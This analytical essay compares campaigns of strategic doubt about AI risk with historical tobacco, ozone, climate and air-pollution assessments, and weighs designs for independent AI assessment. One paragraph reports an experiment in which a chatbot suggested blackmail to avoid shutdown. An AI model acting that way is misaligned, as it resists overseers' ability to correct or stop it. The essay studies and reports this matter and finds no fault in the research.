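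The tactic could do more damage to an international assessment than to a senator. Both the UN AI Panel and the International AI Safety Report have Chinese participants. If working with Chinese scientists is enough to discredit a warning, an American politician can dismiss both assessments without reading them.

Others on this side attack the critics as a group. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, blames a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for the public's dislike of AI, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*. After someone threw a firebomb at the home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, the company's Chris Lehane blamed the rhetoric of "doomers". An online account in the suspect's name had mentioned a book predicting that superintelligent AI would kill everyone. It is reasonable to ask whether such rhetoric encourages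 violence, but the answer doesn't affect whether the prediction is correct.

### Free-market think tanks

Free-market groups such as the Cato Institute and the Competitive Enterprise Institute generally argue that people should be free to try new technology without asking permission, and that courts and existing laws can deal with the harms afterward. They also warn that complicated rules protect big companies from small rivals. Charles Koch co-founded Cato, and Google has listed both groups among the organizations it supports.

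Their principle puts the burden of proof on whoever suspects harm, as Robert Kehoe's rule did for leaded gasoline. Kehoe presented his rule as scientific caution, while the think tanks openly defend theirs as a political choice. A person can accept every finding about AI risk and still prefer compensating victims to restricting inventors. That position fails if the harm is too large for anyone to compensate, so free-market thinkers have a motive to doubt the most extreme risks, as accelerationists do.

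The case for suspecting these groups of strategic doubt rests mainly on their work on climate. In a *Los Angeles Times* article, Oreskes and Conway place both among the leading think tanks in a network that attacked environmental science. This is a reason to check their claims about AI, but it isn't evidence that the claims are insincere or wrong.

### Critics who put present harms first

The critics who see talk of catastrophe as a distraction have a different complaint. Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025), in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, set out the position of AlgorithmWatch, where Kayser-Bril also works. They say they take long-term risks seriously but object to making superintelligence the center of the debate. They argue that people who treat superintelligence as inevitable stop asking whether anyone should build it.

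They also object to the arithmetic of longtermism, the view that effects on the far future should dominate our decisions. Suppose a project lowers the chance of extinction by one in a million, and 10 quadrillion people could live in the future if humanity survives. The project then saves 10 billion lives in expectation, more than are alive today. No project against discrimination or surveillance could match that, however strong the evidence for it. Loi and his co-authors add that the probabilities in such sums are only opinions gathered from experts.

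This is a good objection to longtermism but a weaker one to worrying about AI. A 1% chance of killing everyone now alive means about 80 million expected deaths, without counting future people. The critics can still answer that nobody knows whether the chance is 1%.

Charitable foundations fund much of this camp. The Distributed AI Research Institute, which the computer scientist Timnit Gebru founded in 2021, started with $3.7 million from the Ford and MacArthur foundations and others. Loi and his co-authors question their opponents' motives, writing that longtermism "conveniently focuses on risks that don't threaten current business models". But unlike people who attack scientists instead of their findings, they also argue at length against the ideas themselves.

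### The safety movement and its paid creators

People in the AI safety movement believe that humans may lose control of AI systems more capable than themselves, which could lead to human extinction. Some want to halt work on superintelligence immediately. The movement's most influential donors are Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Jaan Tallinn, an early employee of Skype. Both invested early in Anthropic. Loi and colleagues report that Moskovitz's philanthropy, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), had directed $336 million to AI safety research.

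The movement, which for years concentrated on persuading elites, now also pays people who make online videos. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, all the videos on the YouTube channel of ControlAI, a British nonprofit, drew just over 8,000 views in 2025 and early 2026. One of its paid collaborations drew 1.6 million, and an episode it sponsored of the science show SciShow drew 1.8 million. The Future of Life Institute has funded 30 projects and planned to spend $100,000 a month. The Frame Fellowship supported about a dozen creators for eight weeks on condition that 60% of their content dealt with AI's effects on society.

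These groups discuss the payments openly, unlike Build American AI, whose influencers didn't say who had paid them. The creators they pay don't always agree with them. Hank Green, SciShow's host, made a paid post with ControlAI but told the newspaper that he leans toward thinking it's "silly to think AI would kill us". Still, a viewer who sees one video from a fellow may not know that a sponsor set a quota for the subject.

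Selective sharing is the more worrying sign. Drew Spartz, who makes videos about AI safety, covered an Anthropic experiment in which a chatbot suggested it might use blackmail to avoid a shutdown. Few people watched until he replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", citing a detail deep in Anthropic's paper. The video then reached 10 million views. The detail was real, but a title is too short to explain that it came from an invented scenario in which nobody could be hurt.

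Some of the movement's writers also overstate how much experts agree. In his survey *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021), the safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy compares people who deny AI risk to those who deny climate change. He defines AI risk skeptics as people who question the consensus "of the AI Safety community", and he discounts most other AI researchers as the wrong experts. But people who already think AI is dangerous are more likely to enter that field, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among climate scientists. It lacks the social diversity that Miller looks for in a consensus. Yampolskiy concedes that the evidence about future superintelligence is weaker than the evidence about existing systems, and that "skepticism" is a reasonable word for doubts about superintelligence.

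### Why sincerity makes a campaign harder to spot

The most telling sign of a doubt campaign is private knowledge that contradicts its public claims. Sincere campaigners have no such knowledge, so their private files would contain the same beliefs they state in public. An investigator can still examine how they respond to evidence. In the comments on Pielke's post, a reader recalled that Harvey Brooks had proposed testing each side in the 1980s by asking what evidence would change its mind.

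Another reader answered the challenge by saying he would trust climate models once weather models had predicted rain, wind, cloud and lightning for every hour and place on earth, with 95% accuracy, for ten years. He admitted his conditions looked ridiculous. He was probably sincere, but no possible result could have persuaded him.

The Marshall Institute's standard was less absurd but also hard to meet. Kueter told Congress in March 2007 that the evidence for human-caused warming was "suggestive" but did not "constitute proof". He relied mostly on reports from 2001, one of which said that recent changes were "likely mostly due to human activities". A month before he testified, the IPCC had released a new report that raised its confidence in a human cause to at least 90%. Kueter said the new report suggested no major change in the uncertainties.

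Disclosure works less well against such groups because their funding doesn't explain their views. When critics publicized ExxonMobil's donations, Kueter truthfully replied that the institute had held its position before it received the money. He also said that private foundations were spending $35 million to $50 million a year on climate projects, and the federal government $2 billion to $4 billion on climate and related research. He argued that if funders bought conclusions, these funders must have done so too. But since 2001 the federal money had come from the Bush administration, which had little reason to pay for alarming findings.

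### How overstated risk damages an assessment

Selective sharing can exaggerate a risk as well as hide it. If the product in the earlier example were harmless, about 17 of the 100 small studies would wrongly point to harm. A safety group that forwarded only those studies could convince an official that the product was dangerous.

A group that warns too often also makes its true warnings less useful. Suppose an official thinks a new AI model has a 10% chance of being dangerous. If a group warns about 90% of dangerous models and only 10% of safe ones, its warning should raise her estimate to 50%. If it warns about 60% of safe models instead of 10%, its warning should raise her estimate only to 14%. She would be right to discount the warning, but she might then ignore the group when it has found a real danger.

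The damage can spread to people who never exaggerated. Merve Hickok, who heads the Center for AI & Digital Policy, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that money on both sides has polarized the field, so policymakers now see AI safety as something to embrace or resist. If campaigners present the UN AI Panel's warning that catastrophe is possible as a prediction, and the catastrophe doesn't come, opponents can blame the panel for a claim it never made.

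## Which ways of running an assessment have withstood attack?

Company lobbyists, governments and sincere campaigners have all attacked assessments by calling the people who wrote them biased. In 1962 the US Surgeon General, Luther Terry, tried to prevent that charge by letting the tobacco industry veto candidates for the committee that would judge whether cigarettes were harmful.

### A committee the industry had approved

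In July 1962 Terry met with health charities, medical societies, federal agencies, the Tobacco Institute and Clarence Cook Little, the scientific director of the industry's research committee. As LeMaistre, Shopland and Farber recount in *Clearing the Air* (2024), the group drew up a list of 155 scientists and doctors, leaving out anyone who had taken a strong public position on smoking. The organizations could then each strike any name for any reason, and they struck five. Peter Hamill, the government doctor who managed the selection, said that the tobacco representatives had struck none of the five. He chose ten members, including two whom the industry's side had first proposed.

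The staff had to be neutral too. Herman Kraybill, the study's executive director, told a reporter that the evidence "definitely suggests that tobacco is a health hazard". Hill & Knowlton circulated the interview within the industry, and Kraybill had to step down before the committee first met. Terry never replaced him, so Hamill did both jobs for nine months, until exhaustion and ruptured discs in his neck forced him to take medical leave.

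David Rutstein of Harvard Medical School complained to the White House that the selection had become "a popularity contest". He argued that the rule shut out the people who knew most, because almost everyone who had worked on the problem had taken a stand. The committee made up for this with a large review, which covered more than 7,000 articles and drew on over 150 consultants, according to the National Library of Medicine's *The 1964 Report on Smoking and Health*. Officials had hoped to save time by relying on a partly industry-funded book of nearly 1,000 pages that summarized the older research. But most of the consultants who checked the book found its conclusions biased, so the committee went back to the original studies.

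Eugene Guthrie, who took over from Hamill, described the work in the LBJ Presidential Library's *Oral History Transcript* (1990). Three of the ten members nearly chain-smoked. They put a conclusion in the report only if all ten agreed, which they did most readily about lung cancer. They called smoking habit-forming but not addictive, because they thought the research didn't yet support the stronger word. After tobacco shares fell on a rumor about the findings, Guthrie moved the staff into a bomb shelter under a library and printed drafts at night in different government departments' print shops.

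When Terry released the report in January 1964, the companies "couldn't blast the Committee", Guthrie recalled, because they had approved its members. In 1959, Little's rebuttal had run in the same news stories as the previous Surgeon General's warning. The evidence was also stronger by 1964, and reporters had two hours to read the report before they could ask questions, so the veto wasn't the only change. But a veto can weaken critics' attacks even if they never use it, because they can't complain later that they had no chance to object.

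It did not protect the government's later efforts against smoking. Members of Congress from tobacco states kept its new smoking office short of money. When health officials printed a poster saying that 100,000 doctors had quit, tobacco interests demanded all 100,000 names, though the figure was an estimate from a sample survey.

The process was also slow. Four health charities asked for a commission in June 1961, two and a half years before the report. Britain's Royal College of Physicians concluded in early 1962 that smoking caused lung cancer. American officials could have reached the same conclusion without giving the companies a veto, but would have had more trouble getting it accepted.

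To copy this design for AI, governments would have to let companies and their critics strike names from a long list before appointing anyone. They would probably also have to drop the rule against public positions, because it would exclude Yoshua Bengio, who leads both international assessments, and the AI company employees who signed the July 2026 warning. Neither assessment let companies strike names. The UN Secretary-General picked 40 people for the UN AI Panel and the General Assembly voted on the whole list, so Ukraine could object to Russia's nominee only after the choice. A veto over names might not have satisfied the United States, which objected to the UN's role and not to the members.

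### The ozone layer

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs, the gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, would rise into the stratosphere and destroy ozone. Ozone blocks ultraviolet light, which causes skin cancer. In response, CFC makers bought full-page newspaper advertisements questioning the science, and a trade magazine suggested that the two chemists were working for the KGB (Andersen, Sherman and colleagues, 2018, *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances*).

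Then some companies broke with the rest of the industry. S.C. Johnson sold sprays without CFCs and advertised against competitors that still used them. The alternatives were cheaper, and almost every American company had switched by the time the government banned nonessential uses in 1978. European manufacturers kept denying that alternatives were available, even though the cans they exported to the United States no longer contained CFCs. Refrigeration companies, which had no cheap replacement, disputed the science into the late 1980s.

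Antarctic research stations recorded a drop in ozone of about 20% in 1981, but nobody published the result that year. In 1985 the British Antarctic Survey reported that ozone over Antarctica had fallen sharply every spring since at least 1981. Its scientists correctly blamed CFCs before anyone had proved the cause. In September 1987, 24 countries and the European Commission signed the Montreal Protocol, which required them to cut CFC use by roughly half.

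DuPont, the largest producer, still refused to stop making CFCs. In the 1970s it had promised to quit if credible evidence showed that they endangered health, so unlike the cigarette companies, it had said what finding would change its position. Three senators asked it to stop in February 1988, and its chairman declined in March, according to NJIT's *Additional Dates of Interest*. That month the Ozone Trends Panel, an international group of scientists organized by NASA and other agencies, announced that ozone had fallen by 1.7 to 3% over the Northern Hemisphere. Within three weeks of its refusal, DuPont said it would stop making CFCs as substitutes became available.

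The ozone losses were small but no longer confined to Antarctica. Molina and Rowland had estimated that a 10% loss could cause as many as 80,000 extra skin cancers a year in the United States. If the harm is proportional to the loss, a 1.7% loss could cause up to about 14,000 extra cases a year, and a 3% loss up to 24,000.

DuPont could hardly dismiss the panel as hostile outsiders, because its members included not only Rowland but also Mack McFarland, an atmospheric scientist at DuPont. Watson, the panel's chair, lists both in his *Introduction*. An industry research program also helped publish the World Meteorological Organization's *Report of the International Ozone Trends Panel 1988* (1988). The Los Angeles Times reported in *The Nation* (1988) that by September the head of the EPA was citing the panel to argue for deeper cuts than the treaty required.

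Mostafa Tolba, who ran the UN Environment Programme, then set up four standing panels to advise the treaty's members on the science, the environmental effects, the technology and the economics. He recruited engineers from industry and the military for the technology panel, mostly from organizations that had already pledged to give up CFCs. If a company claimed that it couldn't do without CFCs, the panel could ask someone who had stopped using them. Governments could not censor the panels' findings. The treaty's members went on to strengthen it repeatedly, and by 2017 the world had phased out 99% of the chemicals the treaty controls. NOAA, the US atmospheric agency, credits the treaty with the start of the ozone layer's recovery.

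DuPont also had a financial reason to change its mind. In 1987 experts working for the EPA estimated that substitute chemicals would cost three to five times as much to produce as CFCs, which sold for $1.30 to $1.75 a kilogram. A company with a head start on the substitutes could gain from a rule that forced its customers to buy them. Some skeptics claimed that chemical companies had invented the ozone scare for this purpose. In the end only about 15% of former CFC uses switched to related fluorine chemicals, but that figure counts uses rather than revenue, and DuPont couldn't have known the outcome in 1988.

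The timing suggests that the assessment mattered, because the outlook for substitutes is unlikely to have changed much in those three weeks. European spray-can manufacturers also had a cheap substitute and kept using CFCs, so having one isn't always enough. But the treaty had already guaranteed that the CFC market would shrink, and DuPont made its pledge conditional on substitutes. The panel probably determined the timing of DuPont's decision, while substitutes made the decision financially possible. Andersen and colleagues, who credit the panels' independence, helped to run the treaty's institutions, so they have some stake in that account.

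An AI version of the technology panel would ask company engineers which safeguards work, what they cost and how soon everyone could adopt them. But AI companies have less to gain from a strict rule than DuPont had, because none of them has a safer substitute for its most capable models that it could sell at several times the price.

The UN AI Panel already includes people from industry. Four of its 40 members work mainly for big American technology companies, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. The International AI Safety Report lets companies comment on drafts. In both cases, it is hard to check what the companies' experts say. Rowland could check McFarland's claims against satellite and ground measurements, but only a company and the testers it admits can examine its unreleased models.

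### Review and approval at the IPCC

The climate panel puts its drafts through two rounds of scientific review before publishing, and invites outside experts, including its critics, to comment. In one recent cycle, 782 authors assessed 66,000 articles and received almost 200,000 comments, or about 250 per author, according to *Publics and UK parliamentarians underestimate the urgency of peaking global greenhouse gas emissions*. With so many comments on file, critics can't easily claim that the authors never heard opposing views.

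The IPCC still made errors. Its 2007 report wrongly predicted that the Himalayas would lose their glaciers within about 25 years, as *What Can Be Learned from Experience with Scientific Advisory Committees* recounts. After this and other controversies, the UN asked the InterAcademy Council, an organization of science academies, to review the IPCC in 2010. The council judged the process successful overall but found that authors had expressed high confidence in some statements that had little evidence behind them. It also criticized the IPCC's slow response to its mistakes and called for a "rigorous conflict-of-interest policy", which the panel still lacked after 22 years.

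The IPCC (2011) took up that recommendation the following May and approved a policy in November. Under the current version, IPCC (2024), someone has a conflict of interest if they could gain directly and materially from a report's conclusions. A strongly held opinion counts as bias, which the IPCC handles by choosing authors with different views. An author who owns oil shares may therefore have a conflict, while one who has campaigned for lower emissions for no personal gain does not.

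Authors disclose their jobs, consulting, research funding and investments before they start, and report any changes every year. Someone with a conflict that can't be resolved may not serve unless their contribution is unique and the risk is manageable. When a committee grants this exception, it publishes the conflict and its reasons. It keeps all other disclosures confidential and eventually destroys them, so outsiders have to trust its judgment. The rules don't cover the government delegates who approve the summary, so a delegate from an oil-exporting country can negotiate the wording of a sentence about oil without disclosing any interests.

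Government delegates must unanimously approve the IPCC's summary for policymakers, line by line, which makes it harder for governments to disown the result. In 2009 Rajendra Pachauri, then the IPCC's chair, told world leaders that their governments had "full ownership" of its latest report, according to *Governmental Approval*. Four governments still refused to "welcome" the 2018 report on 1.5°C of warming.

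Critics complain that line-by-line approval weakens the text. In 2023, for example, Finland wanted the summary to call fossil fuels the root cause of climate change, but Saudi Arabia objected and the line stayed out, according to EcoWatch's *How National Negotiators Influenced the Final Text*. Authors can sometimes resist. In 2013 China, Saudi Arabia and Brazil opposed the idea of a carbon budget, the total amount of carbon dioxide the world can emit before reaching a given level of warming. *Changing climate change* reports that the authors had heard rumors of trouble and made sure they could support every sentence in the underlying chapter. The carbon budget stayed in the summary, although it was the last part to be approved.

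Most government-related changes are less dramatic. Researchers who tracked one summary through all its drafts found that the authors had made most of the revisions before the delegates met, largely for clarity and rigor. But counting changes can't settle the complaint, because one missing sentence about fossil fuels may matter more than many clarifications.

Participants in a workshop described in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) expected an AI body built like the IPCC to face the same political pressure. They noted that the IPCC's reports had historically understated the pace of climate change compared with the upper range of model projections. This is weak evidence of such pressure, since a careful forecast will usually fall below the upper range, but the concern is well founded.

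Each IPCC assessment cycle also takes six to seven years. Governments have been arguing over the schedule for the next one, and the Union of Concerned Scientists warns in *Delays and Disagreements* that the science could arrive too late for the Paris Agreement's review of progress.

Both AI assessments avoid this problem because they don't require government approval. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI plans its next annual report for May 2027 and can publish shorter briefs on fast-moving issues in the meantime, according to its *Preliminary Report* page. These briefs get less scientific scrutiny than the annual reports. The International AI Safety Report published two short updates between its first and second editions. Both can therefore respond within months, at least to public research.

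They could still give governments a say but not a veto. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) proposed letting a government council review the UN panel's report and add footnotes. Under that rule, Saudi Arabia could have objected to Finland's sentence in a footnote, and readers would have seen both the sentence and the objection.

The UN AI Panel is weaker on conflicts of interest. The resolution that created it included no process for setting its rules of procedure. Tech Policy Press' *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* reports that three rich governments and a private fund built on technology wealth pay for the panel's work. In September, *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that the panel had close ties to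 donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic. Opponents can use such ties to avoid discussing the panel's findings.

The panel could disclose its members' interests in several ways. The European Medicines Agency puts its experts' declarations in a searchable public database, and the World Health Organization discloses interests before meetings and reports. Public declarations would suit an AI panel better than the IPCC's confidential forms. Too many AI researchers have industry ties for the panel to exclude them all, so readers need to know which ties each member has.

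### The Health Effects Institute and the Six Cities study

In 1993 Harvard researchers published a study of about 8,000 adults in six American cities. After accounting for smoking and other differences, they found that the death rate in Steubenville, Ohio, the most polluted of the six, was 26% higher than in Portage, Wisconsin, the least polluted. The EPA relied heavily on the study when it set limits on fine particles in 1997. Industry groups demanded the raw data. The researchers had promised to keep the participants' health records confidential, and opponents called the study "secret science".

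The EPA, Congress and industry agreed to ask the Health Effects Institute to check the study, along with a larger one by the American Cancer Society, according to DieselNet. The EPA and vehicle makers have jointly funded the institute since 1980. An independent board governs the institute, which has complete autonomy in reaching its conclusions, according to its *Reanalysis of the Harvard Six Cities Study* (2000). The Harvard team gave the institute's analysts the confidential records it would not release to the public.

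Krewski, Burnett and colleagues, who carried out the reanalysis, began by comparing a sample of the data with the original questionnaires and death certificates. They found:

- 2 errors in 250 dates of death, and 2 in 250 causes of death;
- 14 errors in 249 answers about dust at work, and 15 in 249 about fumes;
- a programming mistake that had cut the follow-up short in five of the six cities.

Correcting the programming mistake added 14 deaths and 928 person-years of observation, about 1% of the total. None of the errors changed the conclusions, and the team reproduced the 26% figure. It then tried statistical methods the original researchers had not chosen and still found a link between pollution and death.

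The institute published its full set of results, with a commentary by its own review committee and a response from the original researchers, whereas a product-defense firm can choose to publish only the method that makes an effect disappear. Joint funding by the EPA and the carmakers also helped. An analyst with one client has a reason to please that client, but these two funders wanted opposite answers, so the institute could not have pleased both by slanting the result.

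The reanalysis could show that the Harvard team had handled its data properly, but only new data could show whether something else about Steubenville was killing people. Eleven more years of follow-up linked each extra 10 micrograms of fine particles per cubic meter of air to a 14% higher death rate. In 2017 another team found a similar effect in Medicare records, even at pollution levels below the legal limit. Although the independent reanalysis had answered the accusation, Scott Pruitt, who then ran the EPA, raised the issue of secret science again, as Harvard Magazine (2018) reported.

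AI assessments need this kind of check more than any other because companies hold so much of the evidence. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes two cases. OpenAI paid for a mathematics test called FrontierMath and had access to most of the problems and solutions, but the mathematicians who wrote the problems learned this only when OpenAI announced its model's score. Meta submitted a specially tuned version of Llama 4 to a public ranking that differed substantially from the version it released. Both cases raised suspicions that a company had made its model look more capable, not safer, but a company with the same control over a safety test could hide a danger.

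One proposal comes close to the institute's method. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026) proposes that a leading AI conference appoint a confidential panel of five to seven members to examine the evidence behind companies' safety papers. Academic members could not have taken money from a leading AI company in the previous two years. The panel would publish a statement of 200 to 500 words on whether the evidence was adequate, with any caveats. But it would see only what companies submitted, so it could not prevent selective sharing. To match the institute's method fully, the panel would need access to the unreleased model, the records of every test and the right to publish without the company's permission.

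Funding would be harder to arrange for AI risk assessments than it was for air pollution research. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) treats separating who pays from who evaluates as a central problem. Joint funding by government and industry worked for the Health Effects Institute because they were opponents. The US government wants American AI to lead the world, so it and OpenAI might both prefer findings of low risk. Insurers would make better funding partners because they lose money when someone understates a risk.

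An AI version would also have to work much faster. The institute finished in July 2000, three years after the EPA set its limits. An AI model would be long out of date after three years at the pace of progress that the UN AI Panel reports. The checkers would need access to a model before its release and would have to finish within weeks.

Britain's AI testing institute comes closest to this today because it tests some models before release, but it depends on the companies' cooperation. The UN AI Panel and the International AI Safety Report only review existing research and cannot make a company hand over test results.

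## Which laws, disclosures and public messages have weakened doubt campaigns?

A court can order a company to produce its files, while a scientific panel can only ask for them. American courts eventually opened the tobacco industry's files, but the first smoker sued in 1954 and most of the files did not become public until 1998.

### Minnesota's lawsuit

For forty years cigarette makers fought off smokers' lawsuits while handing over few documents. Roberta Walburn (1999), in *The Role of the Once-confidential Industry Documents*, counted virtually none before the 1980s and about 1.7 million pages from that decade's cases. In 1994 another 4,000 pages reached the public through Merrell Williams, a paralegal who had copied them while working for Brown & Williamson's lawyers. Walburn's firm represented Minnesota and the insurer Blue Cross in a suit over the cost of treating smokers. It kept looking,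 although many lawyers thought the documents already available were enough, and obtained about 35 million pages.

The companies objected to almost every request. Their lawyers said they did not understand phrases such as "smoking and health" and "document destruction policies". Walburn's team needed 16 months and eight court orders to get the companies' indexes to their papers. The documents the team received included thousands of pages about beetles that eat tobacco. The team read the documents page by page and copied 1 to 2%.

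The companies had also withheld about 40,000 documents as confidential communications with their lawyers. Judges ordered the documents released, many because they contained science rather than legal advice, and others because the law doesn't protect communications that further a crime or fraud. The team received them near the end of the trial.

The case settled in May 1998, just before the jury began deliberating, for $7 billion, according to Ciresi Conlin's *State of Minnesota & Blue Cross and Blue Shield of Minnesota*. MPR News' *10 years ago today* (2008) reports that the companies agreed to set up a public depository for the documents and said they had settled because they could not get a fair trial in Minnesota. They had not conceded the science. At the trial, Geoffrey Bible, chief executive of Philip Morris, said of deaths from smoking, "I don't know if anybody has died".

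Walburn argues that earlier disclosure would have changed the outcome of decades of lawsuits. She was an advocate in the case, but her best example supports her claim. In 1958 British scientists visited the American companies and reported that all but one of the people they met believed smoking caused lung cancer. The report stayed in the industry's files for almost forty years, and during that time juries heard that nobody had proved smoking caused the disease.

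### The national settlement

In November 1998 the largest cigarette companies settled with 46 more states. The settlement (text posted by Idaho Attorney General, 2018) closed the Tobacco Institute and the Council for Tobacco Research and barred the companies from reviving the council "in any form". They could form new trade associations only with independent officers and lawyers, and state antitrust officials could inspect those associations' records if they suspected a violation. The companies also had to put the documents from the states' lawsuits online.

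Two exceptions weakened the agreement. The companies could still withhold privileged documents and trade secrets, and *Tobacco Company Efforts to Influence the Food and Drug Administration* reports that some key papers stayed secret for this reason. The agreement also banned material misrepresentations about health but exempted any position a company took before a court, legislature or regulator, where doubt does the most to delay a rule.

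By 2009 about 70 million pages of tobacco company files were public. Hurt, Ebbert and colleagues write in *Open doorway to truth* that few single events have had so dramatic an effect on tobacco control as their release. Richard Hurt was not a neutral judge, since he had been Minnesota's first witness in its case against the companies. Americans did smoke less after 1998, but the companies had also raised prices by 45 cents a pack to cover the settlement, and higher prices discourage even smokers who have never heard of the files.

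The archives have since grown too large for anyone to read. One library at the University of California, San Francisco holds about 150 million pages. In 2026, Akselrad and Proctor introduced INDRA, an AI tool that runs on Anthropic's Claude and searches that library together with collections on toxic chemicals and tobacco advertising. The researcher chooses which documents the model may use, the tool labels anything the model adds from its training, and a separate script checks each quotation against the source. Historians can now search for a phrase such as "please destroy" across several industries at once, but only in files whose release someone has already forced.

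### The racketeering judgment

The Justice Department sued the cigarette companies in 1999. In 2006 Judge Kessler found that they had broken racketeering law by deceiving the public. She banned terms such as "light" and "low tar" and ordered the companies to publish corrections on five topics, including addiction and the health effects of smoking.

The judgment cost the companies little. California Healthline's *Federal Judge Rules Against Tobacco Companies* reports that the government had sought $130 billion for programs to help smokers quit, then cut its total demand to $14.5 billion. Kessler awarded neither amount, because an appeals court had ruled that racketeering law allowed only remedies that prevent future violations. Tobacco shares rose to new highs after the decision, according to FindLaw's *A judge accepts a claim paralleling the mafia and the tobacco industry*.

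The companies then appealed for years. The American Lung Association's *The Gavel that Unraveled the Tobacco Industry* says the corrections ran in 2017 and 2018. By then almost 64 years had passed since the Frank Statement of 1954, and most of the smokers who read it had probably died.

Seth Baum cites this case in *Countering Superintelligence Misinformation* (2018) as a reason to expect little from the courts on AI. The suit took ten years from filing to the decision upholding the judgment, and it concerned a product that had barely changed. A court would also find it harder to call a statement about a future AI system false than one about lung cancer.

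### Keeping the industry out of policy

Britain first tried cooperating with its tobacco industry. Under a voluntary agreement in 1972, cigarette packs could carry "health hints" such as "leave a long stub", according to Gilmore, Barry and Fabbri (2025), in *Why addressing conflicts of interest is essential to progress*. Britain did not make health warnings mandatory until 1991. A planning document written for one company in 1989 showed that the industry knew such agreements were ineffective. The industry promoted them to avoid binding rules and gain access to officials.

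Researchers began publishing studies of the tobacco industry's internal documents in 1995, and Gilmore and colleagues credit those revelations with leading to a new kind of rule, Article 5.3 of the World Health Organization's tobacco treaty. The article, which took effect in 2005, requires governments to protect health policy from the "commercial and other vested interests of the tobacco industry". Guidelines adopted in 2008 advise officials to meet the industry only when "strictly necessary" to regulate it, and to do so openly.

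Most governments have carried out few of the guidelines' recommendations. In *Controlling corporate influence in health policy making?*, Fooks, Smith and colleagues (2017) checked 155 countries against 24 of the recommendations and found that they had carried out 16%, or about four each. Most of those came from older laws on lobbying and conflicts of interest. The count may be too low because it relied on governments' own patchy reports, and only 15 of the 104 governments the researchers emailed replied. By 2025, 102 countries had reported at least one measure, according to *Implementing the World Health Organization*, but a single rule for a country's health ministry is enough to count.

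There is less evidence on whether exclusion works. Assunta and Dorotheo (2015), in *SEATCA Tobacco Industry Interference Index*, ranked seven Southeast Asian countries and found that governments with more unnecessary industry contact also faced more industry influence on policy. Seven countries are too few to show whether exclusion works, and governments that already favor the industry probably meet it more often. Ralston, Bialous and Collin (2022), in *Firm foundation or neglected cornerstone?*, concede that evidence of Article 5.3's effect within countries is limited. They think it has succeeded mainly in persuading people that the industry has a basic conflict of interest. Finance and trade officials, whose job is to work with business, often find the rule hard to follow.

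An AI version would face a bigger obstacle. By 2005 governments could learn what smoking did without help from Philip Morris, because independent scientists could study smokers. AI companies, as Bommasani and colleagues point out, know the most about their own models, so officials who shut them out would lose much of the evidence. The treaty's guidelines also call the conflict between tobacco and public health "irreconcilable", and few people would say that of a technology that might also cure diseases.

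Gilmore and colleagues argue that the conflict comes from a company's duty to make profits, whatever it sells. Even so, they would let officials consult an industry about how to carry out a policy. *Who calls the shots in tobacco control policy?* found some support for this in Europe, where a few interviewees said tobacco companies had made useful points about implementation. Governments could adapt this rule for AI by requiring companies to supply test results and answer technical questions, while giving them no say in what an assessment concludes or whether a law should follow. In 2026, by contrast, the White House had officials design its secret testing framework with AI developers.

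### Warning people in advance

Some researchers have tried to protect audiences from doubt campaigns instead of restraining the companies behind them. Inoculation means warning people about a misleading technique before they meet it. Cook, Lewandowsky and Ecker (2017), in *Neutralizing misinformation through inoculation*, tested this on climate change in two experiments, with 714 and 392 Americans. In the second, some people read about a petition in which thousands of supposed experts rejected the climate consensus. The petition lowered acceptance of human-caused warming among supporters of free markets. Others first read an explanation of how campaigns use fake experts, illustrated with an old cigarette advertisement that cited 20,679 physicians. The petition did not have that effect on them, although the warning had not mentioned climate.

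In *Inoculating the Public against Misinformation about Climate Change* (2017), van der Linden, Leiserowitz and colleagues used the same petition, which Frederick Seitz had promoted. They asked 2,167 Americans, before and after they read one of several texts, what share of climate scientists accepted human-caused warming.

| What people read | Change in their estimate, in percentage points |
|---|---|
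| A statement that 97% of climate scientists agree | +20 |
| The petition | −9 |
| The 97% statement, then the petition | about 0 |
| The 97% statement and a short general warning, then the petition | +6 |
| The 97% statement and a detailed rebuttal, then the petition | +13 |

Without a warning, the petition canceled all the benefit of the accurate statement. A general warning preserved about a third of that benefit, and a detailed rebuttal preserved about two thirds. One detail in the rebuttal was that the petition's signatures included those of the Spice Girls.

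These are good results for a few minutes' reading, but the researchers measured them immediately, and participants read the warning because they were asked to. A tobacco company could repeat its message for decades. Warnings can also make people too suspicious. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023) reanalyzed tests of games that teach people to spot fake news and found that players mostly became more suspicious of all news, true or false. In debates about AI risk, that suspicion could lead people to dismiss honest skeptics along with paid ones.

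### Telling people what scientists agree on

The 97% statement also changes beliefs on its own, some much more than others. In *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change*, Većkalov, Geiger and colleagues (2024) recruited 10,527 people online and showed some of them such a statement. They calculated effect sizes by dividing the difference between groups by the spread of people's answers.

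The statement improved how accurately people judged the level of agreement by 0.47 standard deviations. If answers follow a bell curve, the average person who read it did better than 68% of those who had not. It shifted people's own beliefs about climate change by 0.06 to 0.10 standard deviations, and a shift of 0.10 puts the average reader ahead of only 54% of non-readers. The statement did not directly increase support for public action. Adding that most scientists call climate change a crisis made no further difference.

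A consensus message can correct the claim that scientists disagree, but it isn't enough by itself to get a law passed. The message worked better on people with right-leaning views and less trust in climate scientists, who had more to learn from it and are also the people doubt campaigns target.

No published experiment seems to have tried either method against doubt about AI risk. Baum proposed both in 2018 but noted that experts on superintelligence had little consensus to announce. A consensus message could still honestly report narrower agreement, such as the UN AI Panel's statement that nobody can guarantee AI agents will follow instructions. An inoculation message needs even less agreement, because it can explain how a lobbyist uses disagreement about extinction to cast doubt on evidence of fraud.

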